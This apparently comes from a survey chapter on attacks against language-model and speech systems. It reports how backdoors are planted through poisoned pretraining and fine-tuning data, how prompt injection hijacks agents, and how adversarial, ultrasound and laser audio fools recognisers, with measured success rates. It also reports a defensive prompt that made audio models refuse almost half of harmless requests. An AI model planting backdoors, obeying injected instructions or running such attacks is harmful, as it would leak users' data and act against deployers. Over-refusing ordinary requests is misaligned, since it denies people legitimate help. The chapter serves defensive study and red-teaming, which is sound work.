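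The attacker therefore has to choose from a list, and the list is very long. If a message has 20 tokens and the tokeniser knows 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token and about 475 billion ways to replace two. The gradient can still help to narrow the search. Let L be the loss, a measure of how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants to avoid or obtain. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

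ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at that position. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is not a small change, so the attacker uses it to pick promising candidates and then tries them on the model. The odd character strings that worked on ChatGPT, described earlier, came from a search of this kind.

Once models followed instructions, attackers often no longer had to search for an input that worked and could write what they wanted in plain English. The old categories assume that the attacker alters an original text with a right answer, so they don't fit someone who asks a chatbot for a forbidden recipe. The size of a change also became a poor guide to its importance. "The clinic closes at five" and "Send this file to the following address" each add one sentence to a letter, but only the second could cause a leak. Newer taxonomies classify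 attacks by where text enters the component and who supplied it.

### Following the text

Text affects a language model both during training and when it runs. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining). They then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples so that it answers questions, refuses some requests and uses tools (post-training). Both stages adjust the model's parameters, or weights. When the model runs, it receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any documents the system has looked up.

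| Entry or exit point | Attacks there | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Some of the pages or files that the developer collects |
| Fine-tuning data | Data poisoning; removal of safeguards | Some of the examples or ratings, or an account with a fine-tuning service |
| Weights | Model poisoning; theft | The stored model, or a site from which others download it |
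| Tokeniser | Disguised text; tampering with the vocabulary | The spelling of an input, or the tokeniser's own file |
| System prompt | Replacement of the developer's instructions | The developer's account or settings |
| User prompt | Direct prompt injection | The user's messages |
| Retrieved material | Indirect prompt injection; planted falsehoods | A web page, email or record that the model will read |
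| Output | Extraction of the model, its training data or hidden instructions | Queries, with a view of the answers |
| Whatever the output triggers | Misuse of tools; hostile code or links | Enough of the input to steer the output |

The points near the top of the table are harder to reach, at least for someone targeting a particular victim, but a successful attack there affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a false note in one clinic's records affects only that clinic.

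### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Experiments on poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, and the two smallest sizes also got half and double that amount.

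Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable damage. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 they saw no successful backdoor. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

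The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison.

However, the figure of 250 is for a very simple backdoor that produces gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

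In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning only the pretraining data. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

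In the strongest version of the attack, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could easily occur in an ordinary request from someone at that company. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent gave the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A rare string that the attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads worked on only 10.5% of prompts with the largest agent. The agents almost never gave the command without the trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor.

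Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose, worked far better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. For the largest agent and the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations reached only 3.2%. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out of training data, since prose is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

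But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents, two thousand times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, and the largest agent then gave the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and another single run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%. Still, an attacker probably needs many more documents to make an agent run a program than to make a chatbot write nonsense.

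How would an outsider get the documents into the training data at all? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments in stored copies instead of posting any. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

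P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to try nearly 200,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements did not work because their main content doesn't appear in the text that the crawler extracts.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. So the gibberish attack, which needs only 250 documents, may be one of the easier ones to stop, while false claims in plausible prose are more likely to get through.

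The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, and fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. Graf and colleagues measured a general leaning, whereas Hu and colleagues measured a response to a specific trigger, which clean post-training did not specifically target. The largest model in either set of experiments had only 4 billion parameters, so results for frontier models could be quite different.

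### Fine-tuning, weights and the tokeniser

An attacker who fine-tunes a model directly doesn't have to get past web crawlers and filters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent this way, with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. As in pretraining, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

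The share of poisoned examples in the training data affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the agent misbehaves even without the trigger, and a defender can catch it without knowing what the trigger is. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to implant the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to conceal it.

Someone who publishes a finished model controls all of this. The victim downloads the weights without seeing the data used to train them, so inspecting their own training data doesn't protect them. An attacker who can only read the weights can't change the model but can steal it and use the copy to prepare white-box attacks.

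The tokeniser gets less attention than the weights, although all text passes through it before reaching the model. Attackers who control only the input text can adapt older character-level attacks, using look-alike letters from another alphabet or invisible characters to turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar series of tokens. A safety filter may then miss a request that the main model still interprets correctly. Attackers who can access the tokeniser's file can change the tokeniser itself, for example so that a token stands for a different word. The file normally comes with the weights, so this is a supply-chain attack.

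### Instructions and data in one channel

The clinic's language model receives everything, from the system prompt to the referral letter, as one sequence of tokens. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the system prompt priority, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a learned tendency. Prompt injection is possible because no separate mechanism stops the model from following instructions in the letter.

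*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old problem. Older software was also vulnerable when it mixed trusted instructions with outsiders' data. Database programmers can largely avoid this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs a customer's name as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, likewise blames the architecture of language models for the risk.

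The database solution is hard to copy because people want language models to act on what they read. If a nurse asks the assistant to do whatever a referral letter requests, the assistant should book the blood test that the doctor asks for but ignore a line telling it to email the patient's file to a stranger. Grammar doesn't distinguish the two requests, so a person would consider who wrote each one and whether that writer was entitled to make it.

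This is why taxonomies, including NIST's categories for generative AI, separate direct from indirect injection by who supplied the text. The distinction also matters for defence. In a direct attack the user is the adversary, and a system with sensible permissions gives him only the access he already has. In an indirect attack an outsider uses an innocent user's access. A column by the Japanese IT company NTT Data Intellilink (2026) quotes an example from the 2026 OWASP list, in which an attacker writes instructions in a support ticket or on a list of software bugs. An employee's AI assistant reads them and uses the employee's permissions to copy private code or a database that the attacker couldn't have opened himself.

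Planted material doesn't have to contain instructions. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. Five malicious documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. Despite its name, the attack doesn't change the training data or the weights, and the model works as intended when it relies on the documents it finds. Sorting attacks by the source of the text correctly groups PoisonedRAG with others that use retrieved material, while sorting by whether the text contains a command would separate it from some of them.

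Unlike the other inputs, the system prompt is one that an outsider can seldom write to. Someone who can has usually already broken into the developer's account, which is a more serious problem than prompt injection. Reading the system prompt is much easier, since a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

### How often does hijacking work?

CAISI tested a form of indirect injection that it calls agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent take harmful actions. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich for office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task and comes across text containing instructions to do something else. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that was among the most resistant in AgentDojo's own tests.

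The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% rate was due more to the age of the attacks than to the safety of the agent.

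CAISI also looked separately at five harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and sending personalised phishing emails. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The agent must therefore have resisted some of the attacks almost every time, which the overall average doesn't show. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, partly because some are much more harmful than others.

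*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 newer models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In nearly all of them, the attacker also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

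These lower rates aren't comparable to CAISI's 81%, which is the rate for one finished attack. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those contestants made while still working out an attack. Contestants submitted only about 68,000 attempts for judging, and 8,648 of these, or nearly 13%, succeeded. The contest also made success harder by requiring concealment, but easier by showing contestants the whole conversation before the attack, which real attackers seldom see.

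The contest is more informative about differences between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the same data, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. The organisers have since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the percentages above describe an older generation of models.

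### The OWASP Top 10

Many developers know these risks from the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, a list first published in 2023 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition to 3 August 2026 on its own site, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates it to 4 August.

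The list ranks risks to a whole application, so it covers more than attacks on the model. The 2026 entries follow, with their 2025 ranks in brackets.

1. **Prompt injection (1)** enters through the user prompt or retrieved material. The entry now also covers instructions in images and sound, and injected text that stays in a system's memory. It includes accidents, since even an honest user's input can change the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend.
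2. **Sensitive information disclosure (2)** concerns the output. It is a result that an attack may produce, but it can also happen by accident when users enter confidential data that later turns up in someone else's answer.
3. **Excessive agency (6)** concerns what the output triggers. It is a design fault, not an attack: the developer has given the model too many tools, too much access or too much freedom to act without approval.
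4. **Supply chain (3)** concerns the weights, datasets and software that a developer gets from others. Some of these attacks change the model, while others only compromise the software around it.
5. **Data and model poisoning (4)** concerns the training data, fine-tuning and weights. This is an attack on the model in the strict sense.
6. **Unbounded consumption (10)** concerns the computing power behind the model. An attacker sends requests that cost little to make and a lot to answer, or enough of them to copy the model's behaviour. The underlying fault is a lack of limits on use.
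7. **Misinformation (9)** concerns the output and needs no attacker. The model is simply wrong, and a person or another program relies on it.
8. **Hidden context exposure (7)** concerns the system prompt and everything else that the model receives out of the user's sight, such as descriptions of its tools. The 2025 entry covered only the system prompt.
9. **Vector and embedding weaknesses (8)** concern the database that finds documents for the model by comparing embeddings. An attack here reaches the model only through what the database returns.
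10. **Improper output handling (5)** concerns the software that receives the output. For example, if a chat window automatically loads pictures from web addresses in an answer, a hijacked model can put private data into such an address and so send it to the attacker. The flaw is in the chat window.

Excessive agency, misinformation and improper output handling are therefore not attacks on the model, though an attacker can take advantage of each. They still belong on a developer's list of risks, because limiting the damage from a hijacked model is often easier than preventing the hijacking. A hijacked model can do little damage if it has no tools and the chat window handles its output safely.

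Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the new edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, says that excessive agency climbed the most, but its own figures show excessive agency rising three places and unbounded consumption rising four. The 2025 edition had dropped model theft as a separate entry, and the new list still covers the copying of models under unbounded consumption. OWASP also defined the list's scope more clearly. The list now covers the model as part of an application and leaves much of what agents do to a companion list.

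The most important change is that the ranking now uses recorded incidents as well as the judgement of practitioners, which earlier editions relied on. For 2026, as Invicti explains, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

The two rankings differ most on misinformation, which is near the bottom of the practitioners' ranking but near the top of the one based on incidents. They also differ on prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first but which would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may be true, but a low count could equally mean that few criminals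 have tried. Vulnerability databases are also a poor source for hijackings because they mainly record flaws in particular products. If an assistant leaks a file and then gives its user a normal-looking answer, as the winning attacks in the contest required, there may be no report to count.

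## Where can a speech system be attacked?

In the clinic assistant, a speech recogniser turns a patient's words into text before they reach the language model. An attacker can interfere at any point, and some of this interference has no counterpart in typed text. For example, a microphone can pick up a command that nobody in the room hears.

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed taxonomy of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label many security surveys use. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Yuxuan Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative taxonomy that sorts attacks by the processing stage they exploit. Both taxonomies start from the same speech recognition pipeline.

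### From sound to text

The microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal and samples it, often 16,000 times a second. It also responds to some inputs that people can't hear. In DolphinAttack, researchers encoded spoken commands in ultrasound, above the 20,000 Hz limit of human hearing, and flaws in the microphone's electronics shifted them into the range of speech. In Light Commands, researchers delivered commands by pointing a laser at the microphone from up to 110 metres away. Later software can't simply filter out the ultrasound, because the microphone has already turned it into an ordinary-looking signal.

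Preprocessing finds the parts of the recording that contain speech and removes noise and high frequencies. It may also lower the number of samples per second. Image systems similarly shrink pictures, and attackers have made pictures that show something different once shrunk. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of attack could work on sound, though they knew of nobody who had tried it.

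Feature extraction reduces the sound to the properties that matter for speech. The recogniser cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples at the rate above, and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as the human ear does:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m is its position in mel. A frequency of 1,000 Hz is about 1,000 mel, and 8,000 Hz is about 2,840 mel, so the lowest 1,000 Hz take up more than a third of this range. (Abdullah and colleagues print the formula with the strength of a frequency in place of the frequency itself.) The recogniser takes the logarithm of the energies because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically. Finally, a cosine transform packs most of the information into a few numbers, the mel-frequency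 cepstral coefficients, and the recogniser discards the rest.

Feature extraction discards so much of the audio that many different sounds produce nearly the same features. An attacker can therefore distort a command until people hear only noise, while keeping its features close enough to the original's for the system to recognise it.

Inference is the job of a neural network, which takes the features and gives each letter a probability in each frame. This is where adversarial examples in the usual sense take effect. To get a chosen transcript y from a recording x, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

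loss(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

The first term measures how far the recogniser's answer is from y. The second, weighted by c, penalises large changes.

Decoding turns the letter probabilities into words. For example, the decoder turns "lloo-cck" into "lock" by merging repeated letters and dropping the blank ("-"). Since the most likely letter in each frame doesn't always give the most likely word, the decoder compares several candidate sequences before choosing one. Attacks at this stage can exploit how a transcript ends. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) builds on earlier work in which a single short sound, added to almost any recording, made OpenAI's Whisper recogniser produce its end-of-transcript marker too early. For smaller versions of Whisper, the sound can be quieter than the earlier work recommended and still keep most of its effect.

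Newer recognisers sometimes merge these stages. Meta's Wav2Vec 2.0 takes raw audio as input and learns its own features during training. Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, like a chatbot, so inference and decoding are hard to separate.

### How Abdullah and colleagues sort the attacks

The taxonomy by Abdullah and colleagues covers only evasion attacks. In 2020, they knew of no poisoning or privacy attacks on speech systems. They describe each attack along several dimensions, starting with whether the attacker wants a particular transcript (targeted) or any wrong one (untargeted).

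They then divide attacks by technique. Optimisation attacks search for a change using gradients, which the attacker either calculates from the model's parameters or estimates by querying the model many times. Signal-processing attacks exploit differences between human hearing and the system's feature extraction. The "miscellaneous" category covers everything else, including attacks on hardware and replay attacks, which play back a recording of the victim.

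Attacks can also be classified by what a person nearby would hear. The audio may be inaudible, sound like noise, or be "clean", meaning that it sounds like normal speech or music but contains a hidden command.

The medium matters because small changes to a sound are easily lost before they reach the recogniser. Sending a file directly preserves them perfectly. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker adds echo, background noise and distortion from the equipment, while a telephone network compresses the sound and loses some of the data. A fourth category, "other", covers cases such as MP3 compression, which does less damage than a phone line. For attacks through the air, Abdullah and colleagues also record the distance, surroundings and equipment.

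One taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about five parts of a speech system: the task (including the training data), preprocessing, feature extraction, inference and decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the system transcribes English. The taxonomy adds a "no-box" level for an attacker who doesn't know even that, such as someone trying to keep a phone call out of a surveillance system's searchable transcripts. The caller can't query the system or see its transcripts.

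The table shows where eight of the attacks in the survey fall. All are targeted except Kenansville, which garbles the transcript of a call while people can still follow the conversation.

| Attack | Technique | What people hear | Medium | Knowledge | Systems attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Optimisation, direct | Clean audio | File | White-box | 1 |
| Taori and colleagues | Optimisation, by queries | Clean audio | File | Grey-box | 1 |
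| Devil's Whisper | Optimisation, direct | Clean audio | File, air | Black-box | 3 |
| Hidden voice attack (2019) | Signal processing | Noise | File, air | Black-box | 12 |
| Kenansville | Signal processing | Clean audio | File, telephone | No-box | 6 |
| Cocaine Noodles | Miscellaneous | Noise | File, air | Black-box | 1 |
| DolphinAttack | Miscellaneous | Nothing | Air | Black-box | 9 |
| Light Commands | Miscellaneous | Nothing | Air | Black-box | 4 |

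The two signal-processing attacks look the most practical. They worked on many systems and needed at most 15 queries, whereas half of the 18 attacks in the full survey required white-box access. But Abdullah and one of his co-authors, Patrick Traynor, helped invent both. The survey lists 15 queries for Kenansville, presumably to a substitute system, since a no-box attacker can't query the target.

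The "miscellaneous" category is the scheme's weak point because it groups laser attacks with Cocaine Noodles, an attack that distorts a command so that people can't understand it but its features survive. Cocaine Noodles nearly fits the definition of a signal-processing attack, and Yuxuan Chen and colleagues classify it under preprocessing, which in their scheme includes feature extraction. They classify ultrasound and laser attacks under the sensor. They assign attacks that use similar-sounding words, such as an add-on for Amazon's Alexa with a name that sounds like a legitimate one, to the language model that chooses between those words. Abdullah and colleagues leave these attacks out because they think the attacks exploit no specific part of the pipeline. Sorting attacks by stage is more useful for deciding which part to repair than for judging how realistic an attack is, which depends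 more on the medium and on what the attacker knows.

### Why not reuse the categories for images?

Most research on adversarial examples began with pictures, so the obvious approach would be to apply the same categories to sound. Abdullah and colleagues give four reasons against it:

- Image classifiers mostly work directly on pixels, while speech recognisers first apply feature extraction that engineers designed by hand. This makes signal-processing attacks possible.
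- Speech unfolds over time, and a recogniser with a memory of earlier sounds forces the attacker to calculate a change for every moment at once. The gradients may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control along the way.
- The output is a sequence of separate letters or words, and choosing among candidate sequences is a step that has no gradient.
- Some recognisers still used older statistical methods, such as hidden Markov models, which researchers had hardly tried to attack.

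Developers often defend image classifiers with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Abdullah and colleagues expect this to fail against signal-processing attacks, because the altered sound and a legitimate one have nearly the same features by the time they reach the part of the system that learns. They also point out that the usual measures of how much an image has changed are a poor guide to what people hear, since a change that is small by such a measure can still sound jarring.

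Yuxuan Chen and colleagues see more in common between image and speech systems. Both have a sensor, some preprocessing and a neural network, and the researchers compare attacks on them stage by stage. They agree that a speech system is harder to attack, partly because it has more stages and partly because the attacker usually wants a whole sentence instead of one label.

Some of the four reasons have become weaker since 2020. Few new recognisers use hidden Markov models or the kind of memory Abdullah and colleagues meant, and Wav2Vec 2.0 has no hand-designed features for a signal-processing attack to exploit. Time is still a problem, and for live speech it is worse than they described, because an attacker trying to disrupt a conversation as it happens can't hear the next sentence in advance, while an attacker altering a photograph has the whole image.

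*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by how much of the speech the attacker has heard: all of it, none of it, or only the part before the attack starts. The paper's own attack is of the last kind and uses a language model to guess what the speaker will say next. It raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate of the best earlier attack on live speech. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The added sound had a hundredth of the energy of the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels.

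Xie and colleagues also report that their attack beat an attack that had the complete recording. Extra information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the comparison attack was probably far from optimal. The distinction is still useful, because the five parts of the earlier taxonomy all concern what the attacker knows about the system and leave out what the attacker knows about the input.

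### Do attacks transfer from one recogniser to another?

Most makers of voice assistants keep their models secret, so an attacker who needs gradients has to prepare the attack on another recogniser and hope that it transfers to the target. This often works for images. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether it works for speech.

Researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with published code, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter them so that a copy would transcribe them as one of 11 other phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings that worked on the copy they were made for. On the other copies, none of them produced the attacker's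 phrase or even placed it among the ten most likely transcripts.

A second set of copies also shared the random seed, and again no recordings transferred. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations, which are enough to give each copy its own decision boundaries. They repeated the test with another method, projected gradient descent, and none of those 239,968 recordings transferred either.

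Some attacks did transfer when the task was as easy as possible. These attacks aimed for the transcript that the recogniser already ranked second most likely, instead of an unrelated command. Recordings with low distortion transferred 6.5% of the time, and those with high distortion 40% of the time.

Yuxuan Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They used the same basic method on an early version of DeepSpeech but made the changes more robust to noise. For the phrase "where is my car", 140 of 141 recordings also worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech and 120 worked on Microsoft's commercial service. For "open the website", none worked on the later versions, but 30 of 69 worked on Microsoft's service. They conclude that earlier attempts failed because the hidden phrase was too faint, and that speech recognition has no built-in protection.

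That is probably right, but the changes were loud. The signal-to-noise ratios for these two phrases ranged from about 4 to 12 decibels, so the added sound had 6% to 41% of the original's energy. A change that loud may contain something close to the spoken phrase, which would help explain why it worked on a completely different recogniser. The two results are compatible if only loud changes carry over to other models.

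Newer recognisers weaken the original finding further. Many use self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from thousands of hours of untranscribed speech before it learns to transcribe. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) used two such models to prepare 85 attack recordings, then tested the recordings on 12 other models. The sound they added had only a thousandth of the energy of the speech. On six of the models, between 50% and 81% of the attacker's words were transcribed as intended. On four models without such pretraining, the figure was below 8%. Olivier and colleagues think that pretraining leads different models to learn similar features, so a change that exploits one model's features also works on another's.

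Their score counts individual words, while Abdullah and colleagues counted only complete phrases. A recording that makes the recogniser output half the words of "transfer money to my account" is a partial success by their measure and a failure by Abdullah's. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), also linked poor transfer to a recogniser's recurrent design and the size of its vocabulary. The zero for DeepSpeech may therefore be correct but may not predict results for its successors.

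Abdullah and colleagues suspected one exception, that attacks could transfer from a public model to a private one fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning changes the decision boundaries only a little. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for untargeted attacks. Adversarial recordings made on public models, including Whisper, raised the average word error rate of versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from 16.4% to 92.6%, without any prior queries to those versions. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness, although a special training method brought the error rate down to 27.8%. Many organisations build their recognisers by fine-tuning public models, so keeping the fine-tuned model private protects them less than they might expect.

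Attacks transfer inconsistently between unrelated models. The attack on live speech transferred between Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which have a similar design, but had almost no effect on Whisper, whose error rate was 4.4%, compared with about 4% for unaltered speech. Xie and colleagues got much the same result with four variants and attribute it to Whisper's architecture. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from a small Whisper model to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, using a method that alters features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them. Whisper's design therefore doesn't prevent transfer in general. A taxonomy that labels each attack simply as transferable or not, as the 2020 survey does, omits the most important facts: which pair of models was involved, how loud the change was, and whether the attacker needed particular words.

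### Recognising the speaker

Speaker identification finds out who is talking. Strictly, identification picks one person from a group, while verification checks a claim such as "I am Mrs Jones", but Abdullah and colleagues treat the two together. The pipeline is the same as for speech recognition through inference, but it has no decoding stage because the system needs only a probability for each speaker.

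Because speech recognition and speaker identification share this pipeline, one attack can often work on both, as both signal-processing attacks in the table did. Attacks on speaker identification have different aims, though. A targeted attack makes the system mistake the attacker for a chosen person, perhaps a bank customer. An untargeted attack only stops the system from recognising the real speaker, which would suit someone who wants to avoid surveillance.

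Speaker identification also has a stage that the 2020 taxonomy leaves out. Before the system can recognise people, they have to enrol by recording a few sentences, from which the system calculates a voice profile. Later it compares each new recording with the stored profile and accepts the speaker if

similarity(profile, recording) ≥ threshold

An attacker can target each part of this rule. Someone who adds their own voice to another person's profile can later get in by speaking normally, without any adversarial example. Someone who steals the profiles has a target to imitate, and the victims can't change their voices as they would a password. An attacker who can change the threshold can lower it to make it easier for any impostor to get in, or raise it to lock out genuine users.

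Tampering at enrolment is hard to place in the general schemes. It resembles poisoning because the attacker corrupts stored data in advance, but the model's parameters stay the same and only one person's account is affected. For a clinic that identifies patients by voice, the practical question is who can create or update a voice profile and what proof of identity they must show.

The most obvious attack on verification is to replay a recording of the right person, since the voice will match. Abdullah and colleagues set replay aside as miscellaneous, and neither taxonomy has a category for cloned voices. Abdullah and colleagues do discuss liveness detection, which tries to tell a human speaker from a loudspeaker. They estimate that a defence must work at about 20 feet (6 metres) to cover a typical American room. One method in their survey worked at 6 centimetres, and the longest stated range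 was 5 metres.

### When the language model hears the sound

An audio-language model takes sound as input without a separate transcription step. Some of these models convert sound into tokens like those for text, some feed the acoustic features to the language model as continuous numbers, and a few do both. Skipping transcription makes conversation faster and preserves information that a transcript loses, such as whether the speaker sounds frightened. However, a filter in the clinic assistant can check the transcript before it reaches the language model, while an audio-language model may have no transcript to check.

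*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks on these models into four layers. It covers jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer.

- Semantic attacks change what the speaker says. The speaker may read out a text jailbreak, wrap the request in a story, or bury it among harmless questions.
- Acoustic attacks change how the speaker says it, through accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking style.
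- Signal attacks change the recording itself, with calculated noise or ordinary effects such as echo and compression.
- Embedding attacks target the model's internal representation of the sound.

The boundaries are not always clear. Feng and colleagues count a change of language as acoustic, although it replaces every word. One of the embedding attacks they describe searches for a harmful sequence of the model's internal speech tokens and then turns it into sound, so the attack enters the system by the same route as a signal attack.

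Feng and colleagues tested the first three layers on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. They also tried two defences: VoiceShield, a filter that checks the audio before the model receives it, and a system prompt that tells the model to be careful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the ten models. The last row shows how often the models refused harmless requests.

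| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Semantic: spoken text jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Semantic: story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Semantic: buried request | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Acoustic: best of 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal: best of 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

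The layers help in choosing a defence. VoiceShield stopped nearly all the spoken text jailbreaks but made almost no difference to the acoustic attacks. The defensive prompt helped against all the attacks, but it also made the models refuse almost half of all harmless requests.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain, because the acoustic and signal attacks counted as successful if any of 20 versions worked, while the semantic attacks had one version each. Preparing and running the acoustic attack also took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for the story. An attacker with only one try may well do better with the story.

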